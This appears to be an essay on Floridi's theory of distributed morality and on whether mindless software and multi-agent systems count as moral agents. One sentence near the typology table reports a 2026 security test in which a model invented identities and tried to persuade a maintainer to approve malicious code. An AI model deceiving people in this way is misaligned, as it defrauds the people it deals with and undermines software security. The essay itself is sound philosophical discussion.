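# Floridi's distributed morality and multi-agent systems as moral agents

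## Moral agents, multi-agent systems and two kinds of reasons

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed morality holds that a network of people and software can do good or evil even when each member's own contribution has no moral value, or too little to matter. The theory builds on an earlier argument by Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders that a thing can be a moral agent without having a mind. If both claims hold, a company, a crowd of users or a person with a phone may be a moral agent, and it makes sense to ask what such an agent ought to do. For individual people, moral philosophers usually distinguish two sorts of duty. Some duties set a goal that everyone shares, such as reducing suffering, while others belong to a particular person, such as the duty to keep one's own word. It is much less clear that a network could have duties of the second sort.

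### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is an entity that can be the source of morally good or evil action, and a moral patient is one that can be affected by it. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, model the action as a message that goes from an agent to a patient and changes the patient's state. They add that "reagent" would be a better word than "patient", since the patient is hardly ever passive and its response partly determines the message's effect. Most adults are both agents and patients. A newborn baby is only a patient, because people can wrong it but it cannot wrong them.

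Writers differ over how much these terms require. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli (2026), in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, define a moral patient as a being that can and should receive moral consideration, and perhaps rights. Floridi and Sanders require less, and count software among the things that can suffer evil as well as do it.

The larger dispute is about moral agents. On the usual view, a moral agent must be the source of good or bad effects, understand the reasons for and against what it does, and be able to act on those reasons. This is why other people can fairly praise or blame it. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) calls this the standard account of moral agency. It usually requires consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity for beliefs and intentions that are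 about something.

The same view lies behind the old division between moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. Floridi and Sanders summarise the tradition as holding that moral evil implies responsibility, which in turn requires enough information, freedom and intention. One of their examples is a healthy person who unknowingly carries a disease. The carrier causes harm as a natural agent, roughly as a contaminated well might, and nobody has done anything wrong.

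This helps explain why blaming a machine strikes people as odd. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* reports that many people think AI lacks the intention that accountability requires, and that praise or blame would mean nothing to it. The word "agent" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies between fields. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) observes that people in AI often describe agents without presupposing any subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, while philosophers typically mean something more demanding. A firm that sells "AI agents" is therefore not claiming that its product can deserve blame.

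In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) depart from the usual view by arguing for a concept of moral agent that need not involve free will, mental states or responsibility. They trace the habit of asking about an agent's mental states back at least to Montaigne and Descartes, and offer their approach as a complement to it. Both sides can accept the thin definition of a moral agent as an entity that can be the source of good or evil action, but they disagree about what else such an entity must have.

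### Multi-agent systems

A multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents, human, artificial or both, considered together. For example, a driver who wants to get across town by nine uses a navigation app. The app suggests a route based on the movements of other phones on the road. Traffic lights along the way adjust their timing to the queues. Thousands of other drivers follow the same app's suggestions, and their movements change the data it uses to calculate the next route, without anyone directing the whole system.

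The number of agents in this story depends on how we describe it. Floridi calls the set of observable features chosen to describe a system a "level of abstraction". At one level, there is a driver who consults a device. At another, the driver and app together are a single agent that turns left. At a third, the traffic network is a single agent that fills a side street with cars.

*Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) uses nearly the same case. It lists a person driving with the help of a GPS among the possible sources of morally loaded action, meaning action that is good or evil rather than neutral. The list is deliberately mixed and also includes individual people, some kinds of web bot, a corporation, and a drone together with its network, pilot and command. Because some of these systems might be entirely mindless, Floridi judges them all by their effect on the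 environment and its inhabitants rather than by motive.

Floridi developed this position in stages. His 2001 paper with Sanders introduced "artificial evil", a third category beside moral and natural evil, to cover the harm that autonomous software can do. In 2004 they set out conditions under which software or an organisation counts as a moral agent, and Floridi says that paper also introduced the concept of distributed morality. He presented versions of the fuller theory from 2007 onwards. It appeared online in November 2012 and in a journal's 2013 volume, which is why citations give either year. In 2016 he added "faultless responsibility", the proposal that every member of a network that causes an outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever anyone intended. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a New Form of Agency" came out in 2026 in a volume edited by Nyholm and colleagues.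 They summarise his thesis as the claim that AI separates agency from intelligence, creating a type of agency that involves nothing like human intelligence. In *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, a review of one of his books, Montanucci (2026) finds that Floridi still identifies agents by the three criteria in the 2004 paper (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) but denies that AI has consciousness, intentionality or purposes of its own.

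### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

The instructions "see to it that promises are kept" and "keep your own promises" usually lead to the same behaviour, but they conflict when breaking one promise would allow several others to be kept. Suppose Ana has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday with her van. She then learns that if she lends the van to three friends instead, each of them can keep an equally weighty promise that they would otherwise break. Under the first instruction she should lend the van, since three kept promises are better than one, but under the second she should help the neighbour, because the other three promises are not hers.

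The first instruction gives Ana an agent-neutral reason, one whose full statement makes no essential reference to the agent who has it. The second gives her an agent-relative reason, one whose full statement must refer back to that agent. We can tell them apart by writing the reason out in full and checking whether a word like "her" or "her own" can be removed without changing the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes Philip Pettit's 1987 statement of this test. Pettit's examples of agent-relative reasons are that a man promised to do something, that it is in his interest, or that it benefits his children.

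The distinction is older than its name. Thomas Nagel drew it in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he called the two kinds "objective" and "subjective". He wrote each reason as a general principle with a variable, p, for the person who has the reason, and then checked whether p turned up again inside the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with a phone call to a friend. If what matters is only that the call will make somebody happy, the principle runs:

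*For every person p and action A: if A will make someone happy, p has a reason to promote A.*

There is no p between "if" and the comma. The friend is incidental, and an equally pleased stranger would have done as well. If it matters that the happy person is the caller's own friend, the principle changes:

*For every person p and action A: if A will make p's friend happy, p has a reason to promote A.*

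Now p appears in the condition, and the reason is agent-relative. Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in 1984. He explained that an agent-neutral theory gives all agents common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. Nagel adopted these terms in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). The standard example of an agent-neutral theory is utilitarianism, on which everyone should promote welfare no matter whose it is, and the standard example of an agent-relative theory is egoism, on which each person should promote their own welfare.

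The test is easy to misapply. Every reason is a reason for someone to do something that this person is able to do, so p always appears in the part that says who is to act. Parfit noticed that if this counted, all reasons would be agent-relative, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only back-references that are not trivial in this way. "Agent-relative" also does not mean "private to one person". Egoism and "keep your own promises" both apply to everyone, but the content of the duty depends on who has it.

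Philosophers still disagree about where to apply the test. Pettit applied it to the reason itself, which causes trouble if reasons are simply facts. When Ana thinks "a beer would make me happy", she arguably has in mind the same fact that a friend reports with "a beer would make Ana happy", which contains no pronoun. The entry therefore recommends returning to Nagel's method and looking for p in the principle behind the reason, with a clause that allows other features of a situation to cancel the reason.

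The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* describe a 2018 proposal by Hammerton to separate rules about "acting such that" from rules about "bringing it about that". The two instructions to Ana differ in this respect as well as in whose promises they concern. An intermediate instruction, "bring it about that you keep as many of your own promises as possible", is agent-relative but would still let Ana break her word this Saturday to keep it twice next week. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for her to do that needs a principle that refers to both the agent and the time of acting.

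Most writers, following Nagel's 1986 book, recognise three kinds of agent-relative principle. Constraints limit what an agent may do, even to prevent more acts of the same kind by others. Under a constraint against stealing, a person may not steal keys even if the theft would stop five other thefts. Partiality means giving extra weight to particular people because of their relation to the agent, as when a father swims to save his own daughter before a stranger's child. Options permit agents to favour their own projects over the greater good. For example, an amateur violinist may spend her evenings practising, although she could do more good by taking a second job and giving the wages away.

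According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that constraints are agent-relative is close to orthodoxy, but some philosophers dissent. In a 2013 article (abstract on PhilArchive), Tom Dougherty calls the orthodoxy the "Textbook View" and argues that deontology, the family of theories that includes constraints, has agent-neutral versions too. The encyclopedia entry gives a principle of roughly this type: the fact that an action would be a violent assault is a reason not to perform it. This principle refers back to the agent only trivially, and it does not imply that anyone has a reason to reduce the total number of assaults. It may help less with networks than it seems to, because one would still have to know whose action the assault was.

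### Who fills the agent's place

An agent-relative principle gives no definite instruction until we specify which agent it applies to. This is straightforward for a single person but difficult in the case of the driver and the app.

Suppose the driver has promised to collect a child from school at half past three, and the company behind the app has promised the residents of a narrow lane to keep through traffic out of it. At twenty past three, the only route that reaches the school in time runs down the lane. If the agent is the driver, the promise to keep is the one to the child, but if it is the company, the promise to keep is the one to the residents. If the agent is the driver and the app together, it is unclear whether it has made both promises or neither. "See to it that promises are kept" avoids this problem because it gives any part of the system that can reduce the number of broken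 promises a reason to do so. In this case, one promise is broken on either route.

This question comes from applying the distinction between the two kinds of reasons to Floridi's theory, and he does not frame the matter this way in *Distributed Morality*. But an early form of the difficulty appears in the 2001 paper. Floridi and Sanders hold that every evil action has a source, but they allow that in a distributed setting the source may be too vague or complex to identify clearly. That gap is tolerable for someone who wants to know how badly a patient has suffered, but more serious for someone who wants to know who must keep a promise.

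Caring only about consequences does not close the gap completely. A rule to maximise actual happiness is agent-neutral, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule to maximise *expected* happiness seems to be agent-relative, because the expectations are presumably the agent's own. The app has data from thousands of phones, while the driver can see that a lorry has just blocked the lane. They expect different results from the same turning, so even a rule about expected results must specify whose expectations count.

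## When a system counts as an agent

Deciding what a driver and an app jointly owe first requires a way to decide whether the two together are an agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders propose specifying which features are under consideration before deciding whether something is an agent, instead of looking for a definition that holds in every context. They think attempts at such a definition keep failing because people describe the same thing by different features without saying which ones they have chosen. Alan Turing took the same approach to intelligence in 1950, when he specified a typed conversation and asked what a machine would have to do in it to pass, instead of defining the word.

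### The method of abstraction

Three people are discussing something they never name. Anne, a collector and potential buyer, says it has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage and has had one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine is not the original, the paint is recent and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says the old engine used too much fuel, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. An eavesdropper would guess that they mean a car, or perhaps a motorcycle, but they could also be describing an aeroplane.

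Floridi and Sanders call the thing under discussion, here a vehicle, the *system*. Each remark gives the value of an *observable*, which is a variable with a declared data type and a statement of the feature it represents. "Number of previous owners" is an observable whose values are whole numbers, and Anne reported the value one. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's level contains security, storage and ownership history, while Carole's contains running cost, market value and maintenance cost. An *interface* is a collection of levels, in this case those of all three speakers. Analysing the system at a level yields a *model* of it, so Anne and Carole have different models of the same vehicle without disagreeing.

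One level can also contain another. If Delia joins in and attends to everything that Anne and Ben attend to, her level is "lower" than Anne's, meaning more concrete, because it includes details that Anne's leaves out.

A system's *state* at a given level consists of the values of its observables at a moment, and a *transition* takes it from one state to another. An external transition involves input from the environment or output to it. An internal transition involves neither, as far as can be observed at that level. If an observer records a vehicle's speed but not the time, the position of the accelerator or the petrol consumed, a rise to 60 miles per hour looks internal. If the observer also records the accelerator's position, the same event becomes external, with the driver's foot as the input.

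### Three criteria

To find the right level for agency, Floridi and Sanders begin with a human being called Jan and the thinnest description that might make Jan an agent, namely a system that starts a change in its environment and does not merely undergo one. An earthquake fits that description too. Some social theorists are content with something about this broad. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, draws on actor-network theory, which gives people and things equal importance in the analysis of society, to argue that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in social life and not only as tools. Floridi and Sanders want to leave the earthquake out, so they lower the level until it registers three further properties:

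- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change state without directly responding to an interaction. It must therefore have at least two states and some internal transitions.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

To count as an agent, a system must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable at the same level of abstraction. Interactivity excludes anything that, as far as the observer can see, neither affects its surroundings nor is affected by them, such as a rock filmed for thirty seconds. Over centuries, the same rock would count as interactive because it erodes. Autonomy excludes devices that only respond to input, such as a hospital thermostat that sets the heater according to the room temperature and the patients' data. Adaptability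 excludes systems that always follow the same rule, however complicated, such as a chess program that plays well but never improves.

The criterion for autonomy is weaker than the word suggests. An observer might record only the colour of the thermostat's casing, which changes with conditions in the room. At that level the thermostat is autonomous, because it changes state with no visible input. If the observer also records the conditions in the room, the thermostat is no longer autonomous. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with self-government, since an observer can create it by ignoring a cause.

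For a similar reason, Floridi and Sanders seem too generous in counting one of their own examples, SmartPaint, as an agent. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations could crack the structure beneath it. They count it as an agent at a level of abstraction that records both the vibrations and the electrical properties because, they say, the paint adapts its state to the data. But their definition of adaptability requires a change in the rule by which the state changes, and the example describes only a change of state.

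### The matchbox machine

A machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads, and described in 1961, clearly illustrates the difference between changing state and changing the rule. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, plays as noughts. It has a matchbox for every position in which noughts could move next, about 300 if symmetrical positions are treated as the same. Each colour of bead stands for a square, and a box contains beads only for squares that are still free. To make a move, an operator finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead at random and plays the square it stands for.

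MENACE learns between games. Noughts makes at most five moves, so the operator has at most five boxes to adjust. After a loss, the operator removes one bead of the colour played from each box used. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour to each box, and after a win, three. Say a box holds four red beads and four blue, and MENACE plays red. The chance of red the next time this position comes up is 3 in 7 after a loss, 5 in 9 after a draw and 7 in 11 after a win. According to Floridi and Sanders, after enough games the random choice can no longer produce a losing move.

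Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what the observer records. Someone who watches one game sees the board at each turn and the result. MENACE responds to its opponent's moves, so it is interactive, and nothing the observer sees determines which square it will choose, so it is autonomous. But one game gives no evidence that its rule for choosing moves ever changes. Someone who watches a long series of games sees the results improve and can show with ordinary statistics that the rule is changing. At this level MENACE is also adaptable, so it counts as an agent.

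A third observer watches the series, looks inside the boxes and reads the manual. This observer sees that only the number of beads changes, and that number is part of the machine's state. The rule (take a bead at random from the matching box, then adjust the boxes according to the manual) stays the same from game to game. At this level, MENACE is still interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

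Organisations qualify as agents in the same way as MENACE does in a series of games. Floridi and Sanders note that a company interacts with its employees, its own departments and other organisations, makes changes of state that it determines internally, and adapts its decision-making strategies. A chain of bakeries, for example, fills orders and pays suppliers, its board revises prices without any customer asking, and after a bad year it changes how it sets them. An auditor with the minutes and the company's constitution might see only fixed procedures, as the reader of MENACE's manual does. This test is easier to pass than the one Christian List and Philip Pettit set for groups, which also requires something like beliefs and goals.

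### Known mechanisms and public weights

This theory avoids the strange result that a machine stops being an agent once someone learns how it works. A player who has read MENACE's manual can still ignore the beads and attend to the results, and at that level of abstraction MENACE remains an agent. Learning how it works makes another level available, but the player can still use the earlier one.

For software, Floridi and Sanders choose the appropriate level of abstraction by what users can access. Users could read the code of early programs, so the appropriate level for those includes the whole program. Most later software comes with its code hidden, so the appropriate level leaves the code out, and at that level software that learns will look like an agent.

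An AI model with public weights falls between these cases. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anybody can download them, which favours the lower level, but as Nyholm and colleagues point out, we cannot fully explain the principles on which artificial neural networks operate. Floridi and Sanders did not consider such models in 2004, but we can apply their criterion that a program is not adaptive if we observe its rule to be a consequence of its state. Someone who has the weights, the conversation so far and the random numbers used in sampling can recompute the whole reply without knowing why those weights produce it. At that level the model follows a fixed procedure, just as MENACE does, so it is not adaptable even though its weights are hard to understand.

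A defender of the model's agency could answer that observing a rule takes more than having the numbers that encode it. Anyone who looks into one of MENACE's boxes can tell which move is likely and why, but nobody can do that with a large network's weights. However, if observation required this much insight, a model would gradually lose its agency at that level as researchers learned to interpret it, even though the model itself had not changed. The simpler reading, that having the numbers is enough, also fits the definitions better, because an observable needs only a type of data and a stated feature, and the strength of a connection in a network has both.

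Whether a model looks adaptable depends more on how long we observe it than on whether its weights are public. A model may change how it answers during a long exchange as a user corrects it, and it then looks adaptable to that user. If its weights are fixed and it keeps no memory between conversations, it starts every conversation with the same rule. An observer who compares only the openings of conversations would therefore find no learning.

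The same reasoning may also apply to human beings. If a complete description of Jan's brain showed that every change of habit was an update of the brain's state under fixed laws, Jan would not be adaptable at that level either. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether such a description is possible. They report that followers of Thomas Hobbes expect science to produce one eventually and that critics think it is impossible in principle.

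Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, think that machines can be distinguished from people by their internal workings. They separate the user's level from the designer's level and imagine artificial agents controlled by tables, some of which the agent can modify and some of which it cannot. To a user, an agent with an unmodifiable table may seem much like a person making choices, but the designer can see the table, which makes the difference from a human being plain. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even when the agent can fully modify its table, is capable of machine versions of learning and intentionality, and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

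The claim about unmodifiable tables conflicts with Floridi and Sanders only if the designer's level takes precedence over the user's. There is good reason to give it precedence when asking what the designer should have foreseen, but that reason does not apply to every question. The argument about fully modifiable tables is compatible with the original theory, since Floridi and Sanders never held that recognising an artificial agent would excuse its creators. They say their analysis shows the need for a better account of creators' responsibilities.

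### The charge of relativism

If agency depends on the level of description, it may seem that anyone can decide whether a system counts as an agent by choosing which features to describe. A company could describe its software only by its outward behavior to shift blame for an accident onto it, or publish the code to sell the same software as a harmless tool.

Floridi and Sanders reply that their method allows many descriptions but does not make them equally good. Two analyses at the same level can be compared directly. Different interfaces can be ranked by how well they meet the requirements of a modelling task, such as being informative, coherent, consistent with the data and able to explain it. They add that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level, so nobody has to consider their moral accountability.

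The matchbox machine gives this reply some support, because MENACE does lose less often as it plays. A machine that chose its squares by rolling a die would show no such trend under any choice of observables. The observer decides whether the improvement counts as a change of rule or of state, but does not invent the improvement. Autonomy is more vulnerable to the charge because an observer can make a system count as autonomous just by leaving out a cause, as the thermostat's casing showed.

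Ranking the levels is harder than the reply suggests. If the best level is the one that informs and explains most, then MENACE's full workings are a better level than its list of results, and MENACE is not an agent. To call it an agent, we have to say that the list of results serves some purpose better, such as deciding whether to play against it for money. That is often reasonable, but people who disagree about an AI system often disagree about the purpose too, and the method gives them no way to decide which purpose should take priority. Floridi and Sanders's appeal to access also means that a firm's decision about trade secrets helps determine whether its product is properly described as an agent.

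Other philosophers avoid the problem by requiring that an agent draw its own boundaries. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the enactivist tradition, which grounds agency in the way living things organise themselves. In its best-known formulation, an agent must distinguish itself from its environment without an observer's help, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its interactions with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions in 2025 and concluded that current large language models are not agents. Whether a system meets these conditions does not depend on the observer, but they rule out most artificial systems from the start.

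### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacle meets all three criteria but is still not an agent. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles. A tentacle senses the chemistry and texture of what it touches and acts on it, so it is interactive. It can move without instructions from the brain and keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being severed, so it is autonomous. It also seems to store patterns of movement acquired through earlier encounters with the environment, which makes it adaptable.

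In experiments by Richter and colleagues in 2015, octopuses fetched objects by gripping them and bringing them to the mouth, and the tentacle itself determined where to bend. Figà-Talamanca asks us to picture a severed tentacle making the same movement. With no mouth to bring the object to, we could not call the movement fetching. It might be inspection or purposeless twitching. The tentacle's movements count as actions only in relation to the whole octopus, which has what Figà-Talamanca calls functional unity, meaning that it both generates its own goals and pursues them. The tentacle does not generate goals, and the brain alone does not carry them out, so neither is an agent.

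AI systems are supposed to be like the tentacle. The software in a self-driving car calculates routes and sends commands to the wheels, but this amounts to driving only because a person wants to get somewhere. Figà-Talamanca therefore proposes calling AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is part of the environment that an agent uses or modifies for some purpose. AI systems are responsive because they react to stimuli and can change their behaviour somewhat independently of the user. They are contested because it is often hard to tell whose action they carry out.

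One objection is that people also depend on a larger whole. A sailor's turn of the wheel, for example, makes full sense only as part of navigating the ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can describe the sailor's movement as intentional even in isolation, which we can't do with a compass. Another objection is that Floridi and Sanders describe a special, artificial kind of agency. The reply is that a concept means little once it is stretched to cover things that fail every traditional requirement, and that a new category would be clearer.

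Floridi and Sanders could accept that the tentacle is an agent at one level and the octopus at another. They deliberately left goals out of their criteria because they thought a description without goals would help with groups and institutions. The tentacle is a counterexample only if agency requires behaviour that we can interpret as purposeful, which they deny. But if the tentacle is an agent, then an immune system, which learns from infections, presumably is too. The term would then cover so many parts of bodies that we would learn little about any one of them by calling it an agent.

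Figà-Talamanca still allows us to speak of agency when we consider an AI system in relation to its user or to the wider system of people and technology around it. A navigation app would fail the test of functional unity, but a driver and an app together might pass, since the driver supplies a goal that both pursue. A whole traffic network would probably fail, because it has no goal of its own. Figà-Talamanca also observes that behaviour can matter morally within a larger system even if whatever produced it is not an agent. Floridi's claim that harmless contributions can add up to harm might therefore hold even if the software that makes some of them is only a scaffold.

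### Agency without intelligence

Floridi holds that AI separates agency from intelligence, and his 2023 editorial *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, in *Philosophy & Technology*, applies this thesis to ChatGPT and other generative models. Van Lier, a philosopher who disputes part of Floridi's position, quotes him as saying that such an agent need not "be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". According to a Moritz College of Law lecture announcement, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi suggests that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are.

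The thesis that AI is agency without intelligence extends the 2004 criteria, which do not include intelligence. Even a machine made of matchboxes can have agency of this kind, but such agents can now do more. How surprising the thesis sounds depends on what one means by intelligence. Nyholm and colleagues remark that if the word means only a capacity for complex behaviour, it seems uncontroversial that AI systems have a form of it. In that sense, AI is not agency without intelligence. Floridi needs the more demanding sense, which involves understanding, and whether AI has intelligence in that sense is still disputed.

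In his own chapter in the same 2026 volume, Nyholm takes the opposing view and prefers to define AI without reference to agency, because he treats it as an open question whether AI systems are agents of any philosophically interesting kind. The two positions are closer than they look, because a system can satisfy Floridi's criteria and still lack the decision-making and practical reasoning that many philosophers associate with agency.

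Fourie asks what type of agency a system has instead of how much. The typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Legal agency means the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. Fourie sorts the eight resulting types by how widely people accept them.

| Type | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult human being | Conventional |
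| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs contracts | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for past atrocities | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | Joint authors liable for libel | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation held morally responsible | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal, or possibly an AI system, with legal standing | Controversial |
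| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie is concerned with practical problems such as one from a 2026 security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie thinks it may become useful to give some AI systems limited legal agency, while still holding their developers responsible, without first settling whether the systems are moral agents. Fourie is much more sceptical than Floridi and Sanders about moral agency in AI systems, and thinks it unlikely that any of them qualify.

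A driver with a navigation app does not fit neatly into any row. Fourie counts an agent as human only if it is a human individual or a collection of human individuals, so the pair is classed as a non-human collective. Legal agency is conventional for such collectives, but only because companies and states have a recognised legal status, which a driver and an app lack.

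## Moral agency without a mind

MENACE counts as an agent when someone watches it over a long series of games, but it does nothing right or wrong by winning at noughts and crosses. Floridi and Sanders add a further condition for moral agency, which depends on what an agent can bring about and not on what goes on inside it. Their critics mostly accept that software can do harm, sometimes in ways its makers did not foresee, but deny that this is enough to make it a moral agent.

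### Two carers on a hospital ward

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. A moral agent is any agent capable of such an action. This definition determines only who or what is open to moral evaluation. Someone who accepts it may still judge a particular action by its results, the intentions behind it or a principle.

Semler (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, warns that a definition based on bad outcomes alone would make a moral agent of a patch of ice on which a pedestrian slips. Floridi and Sanders avoid this because ice does not learn and so fails their test for agency, whatever harm it causes. Animals, however, can pass the test. A cat interacts with its surroundings, acts unprompted and learns from experience, and if the death of a songbird is an evil, a cat can cause evil. *On the Morality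 of Artificial Agents* accepts this consequence and allows that animals can be moral agents without free will, emotions or mental states.

The main argument for the criterion is a story about a hospital. An observer watches a ward through a monitoring system that shows only how interactive, autonomous and adaptable each thing on the ward is, and what effects it has. Two of them, H and W, are looking after patients. Each records facts about a patient's health, makes decisions that change the room's temperature, and revises its procedures when a treatment succeeds or fails. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. Both responded to a new situation, could have acted differently, and were not simply carrying out fixed instructions. By the criterion, both are moral agents. One is human and the other is artificial, and Floridi and Sanders ask whether the reader can tell which is which.

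The reader can't tell the two apart from this description of the ward, but that doesn't show that the description is a good one. The same monitoring system couldn't distinguish a nurse who gives a fatal dose by mistake from one who poisons a patient, and nobody would conclude that there is no moral difference between them. Floridi and Sanders see this difficulty. They treat the main objections to their view as claims that this level of abstraction leaves out something essential, and they examine each supposed omission in turn.

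### A good mail filter

Floridi and Sanders use a *threshold function* to judge whether a moral agent is good or evil. The function takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level of abstraction and returns another value. People agree beforehand on a *tolerance*, the maximum allowed for this value. The agent is good if the value never exceeds the tolerance and evil if some action makes the value exceed it.

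One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is a program that filters email and learns its user's preferences. It misfiles a message when it blocks one the user wants or lets through one the user does not want. The threshold function is the percentage of incoming messages that it misfiles. If the tolerance is 2%, a filter that misfiles 15 messages out of 1,000 (1.5%) passes and counts as morally good, while one that misfiles 25 (2.5%) fails. In their 2001 paper, they had held that a filter did evil if it misfiled any message, but they later thought a percentage more realistic for a program that is still learning.

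The definition needs some repair before use. It requires the function to stay within the tolerance at all times, but a filter that misfiles its first message has an error rate of 100% at that moment. The definition therefore has to set a minimum number of messages or count only the latest thousand. A plain percentage also treats all mistakes alike. A filter that blocks 15 wanted messages in 1,000 passes, while one that lets through 25 advertisements in 1,000 fails, although most users would rather delete 25 advertisements than miss 15 wanted messages. If blocking a wanted message counts ten times as much as letting through an advertisement, the first filter scores 15% and the second still scores 2.5%.

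Floridi and Sanders say that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. For software, the rest of the function can be a formula. For people and organisations, they expect that only part of the threshold can be put in numbers and that some form of consensus will usually settle it. A company's threshold would include equal opportunity for its staff, good service to its customers and honesty towards other firms. Floridi and Sanders do not say which people should decide. The recipient of the mail, its senders and the firm that sells the filter would probably choose different tolerances.

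The function measures whatever its designers put into it, so any moral content in the result has to come from their choice of observables and tolerance. For a thermostat that regulates a hospital ward, the function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, and a failure plainly matters morally. But Floridi and Sanders also imagine a program like MENACE as the opponent in a commercial game. They say it behaves unethically if it still loses after its learning period, because making the game too easy to win might ruin its sales, though most people would call that a poor product.

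### Goals and intentions

Floridi and Sanders consider four things that the description of the ward might have missed: goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility.

They argue that software can pursue a goal and revise it, so the observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables and both H and W would still qualify. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks this misses the important difference: algorithms cannot assess their goals. A self-driving car cannot decide one morning that it wants to see the countryside and refuse to take its owner to work. Some American for-profit colleges use algorithms to find customers for expensive and nearly worthless degrees, by searching the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A human recruiter might become ashamed of this work and resign, but the algorithm cannot. Adding "has a goal" to the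 list of observables does not answer this objection, because Véliz is asking for the ability to question a goal.

Floridi and Sanders call intentions a "nice but unnecessary condition" of moral agency. They argue that requiring intentions assumes some privileged access to the agent's mind, which nobody can guarantee in practice. An observer should therefore rely on what is specified as observable. An agent that plays the "moral game" is a moral agent, whether or not it means to play. Its intentions become relevant only afterwards, when we ask whether it is responsible for what it did.

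This argument has a gap, because a condition can be essential even when it is hard to detect. A patient either has a disease or does not, even if the doctor has no reliable test for it. Semler's thesis suggests how to respect the demand for observable evidence while still requiring a mind. Semler includes mental states among the requirements for moral agency, but holds that any criterion must be testable, at least in principle, and must not depend on what the agent is made of.

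The philosopher Deborah Johnson defended the importance of intentions in a 2006 article on computer systems. As Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri explain, Johnson distinguishes action from mere behaviour. All behaviour has causes, but an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons, because it comes from internal mental states, especially an intention to act. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri apply this distinction to a system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients. Its outputs may change people's lives, but it processes data without any grasp of justice or harm, so they count what it does as mere behaviour. They conclude that Floridi's criteria describe how a system functions but leave out what makes an action moral.

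Johnson treats computers as morally relevant because they carry the intentions of the people who design them. In an unpublished 2004 paper, discussed in Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), Thomas Powers and Johnson compare a speed bump with a pothole. Both slow cars down, but only the speed bump is there for that purpose. They were willing to call it a moral agent for this reason, though they placed the moral responsibility on the people who gave it its purpose. Brey objects that the intention to slow cars down belonged to the designers and traffic controllers, not to the speed bump. By 2006, Johnson's own position was that computer systems are "moral entities but not moral agents".

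In 2008 Johnson and Keith Miller went further, arguing that no fact about a computer system's moral status could force us to call it a moral agent, whatever its features, because it never becomes fully independent of its designers. Semler replies that people are not fully independent either, since genes, evolution and parents have shaped them. This reply works against independence as a test, but it has less force against the observation that a firm can rewrite its software for commercial reasons, which parents cannot do to an adult child.

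### Freedom

Floridi and Sanders answer the objection from freedom by saying that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. At the chosen level of abstraction, the same state can lead to several different next states. They add that these agents pass the usual practical test of freedom, which is whether an agent could have acted differently by choosing differently. They argue that the agents could have chosen differently because the agents have information about their surroundings and meet the three criteria for agency. They consider this sufficient and are glad to avoid the debate about determinism.

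But acting by chance does not amount to choosing. MENACE could have played a different square if the operator had picked a different bead, and nobody would say that this makes it free. The practical test does not answer the objection either, because it assumes that the agent chooses, which the objector denies. Véliz says that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input.

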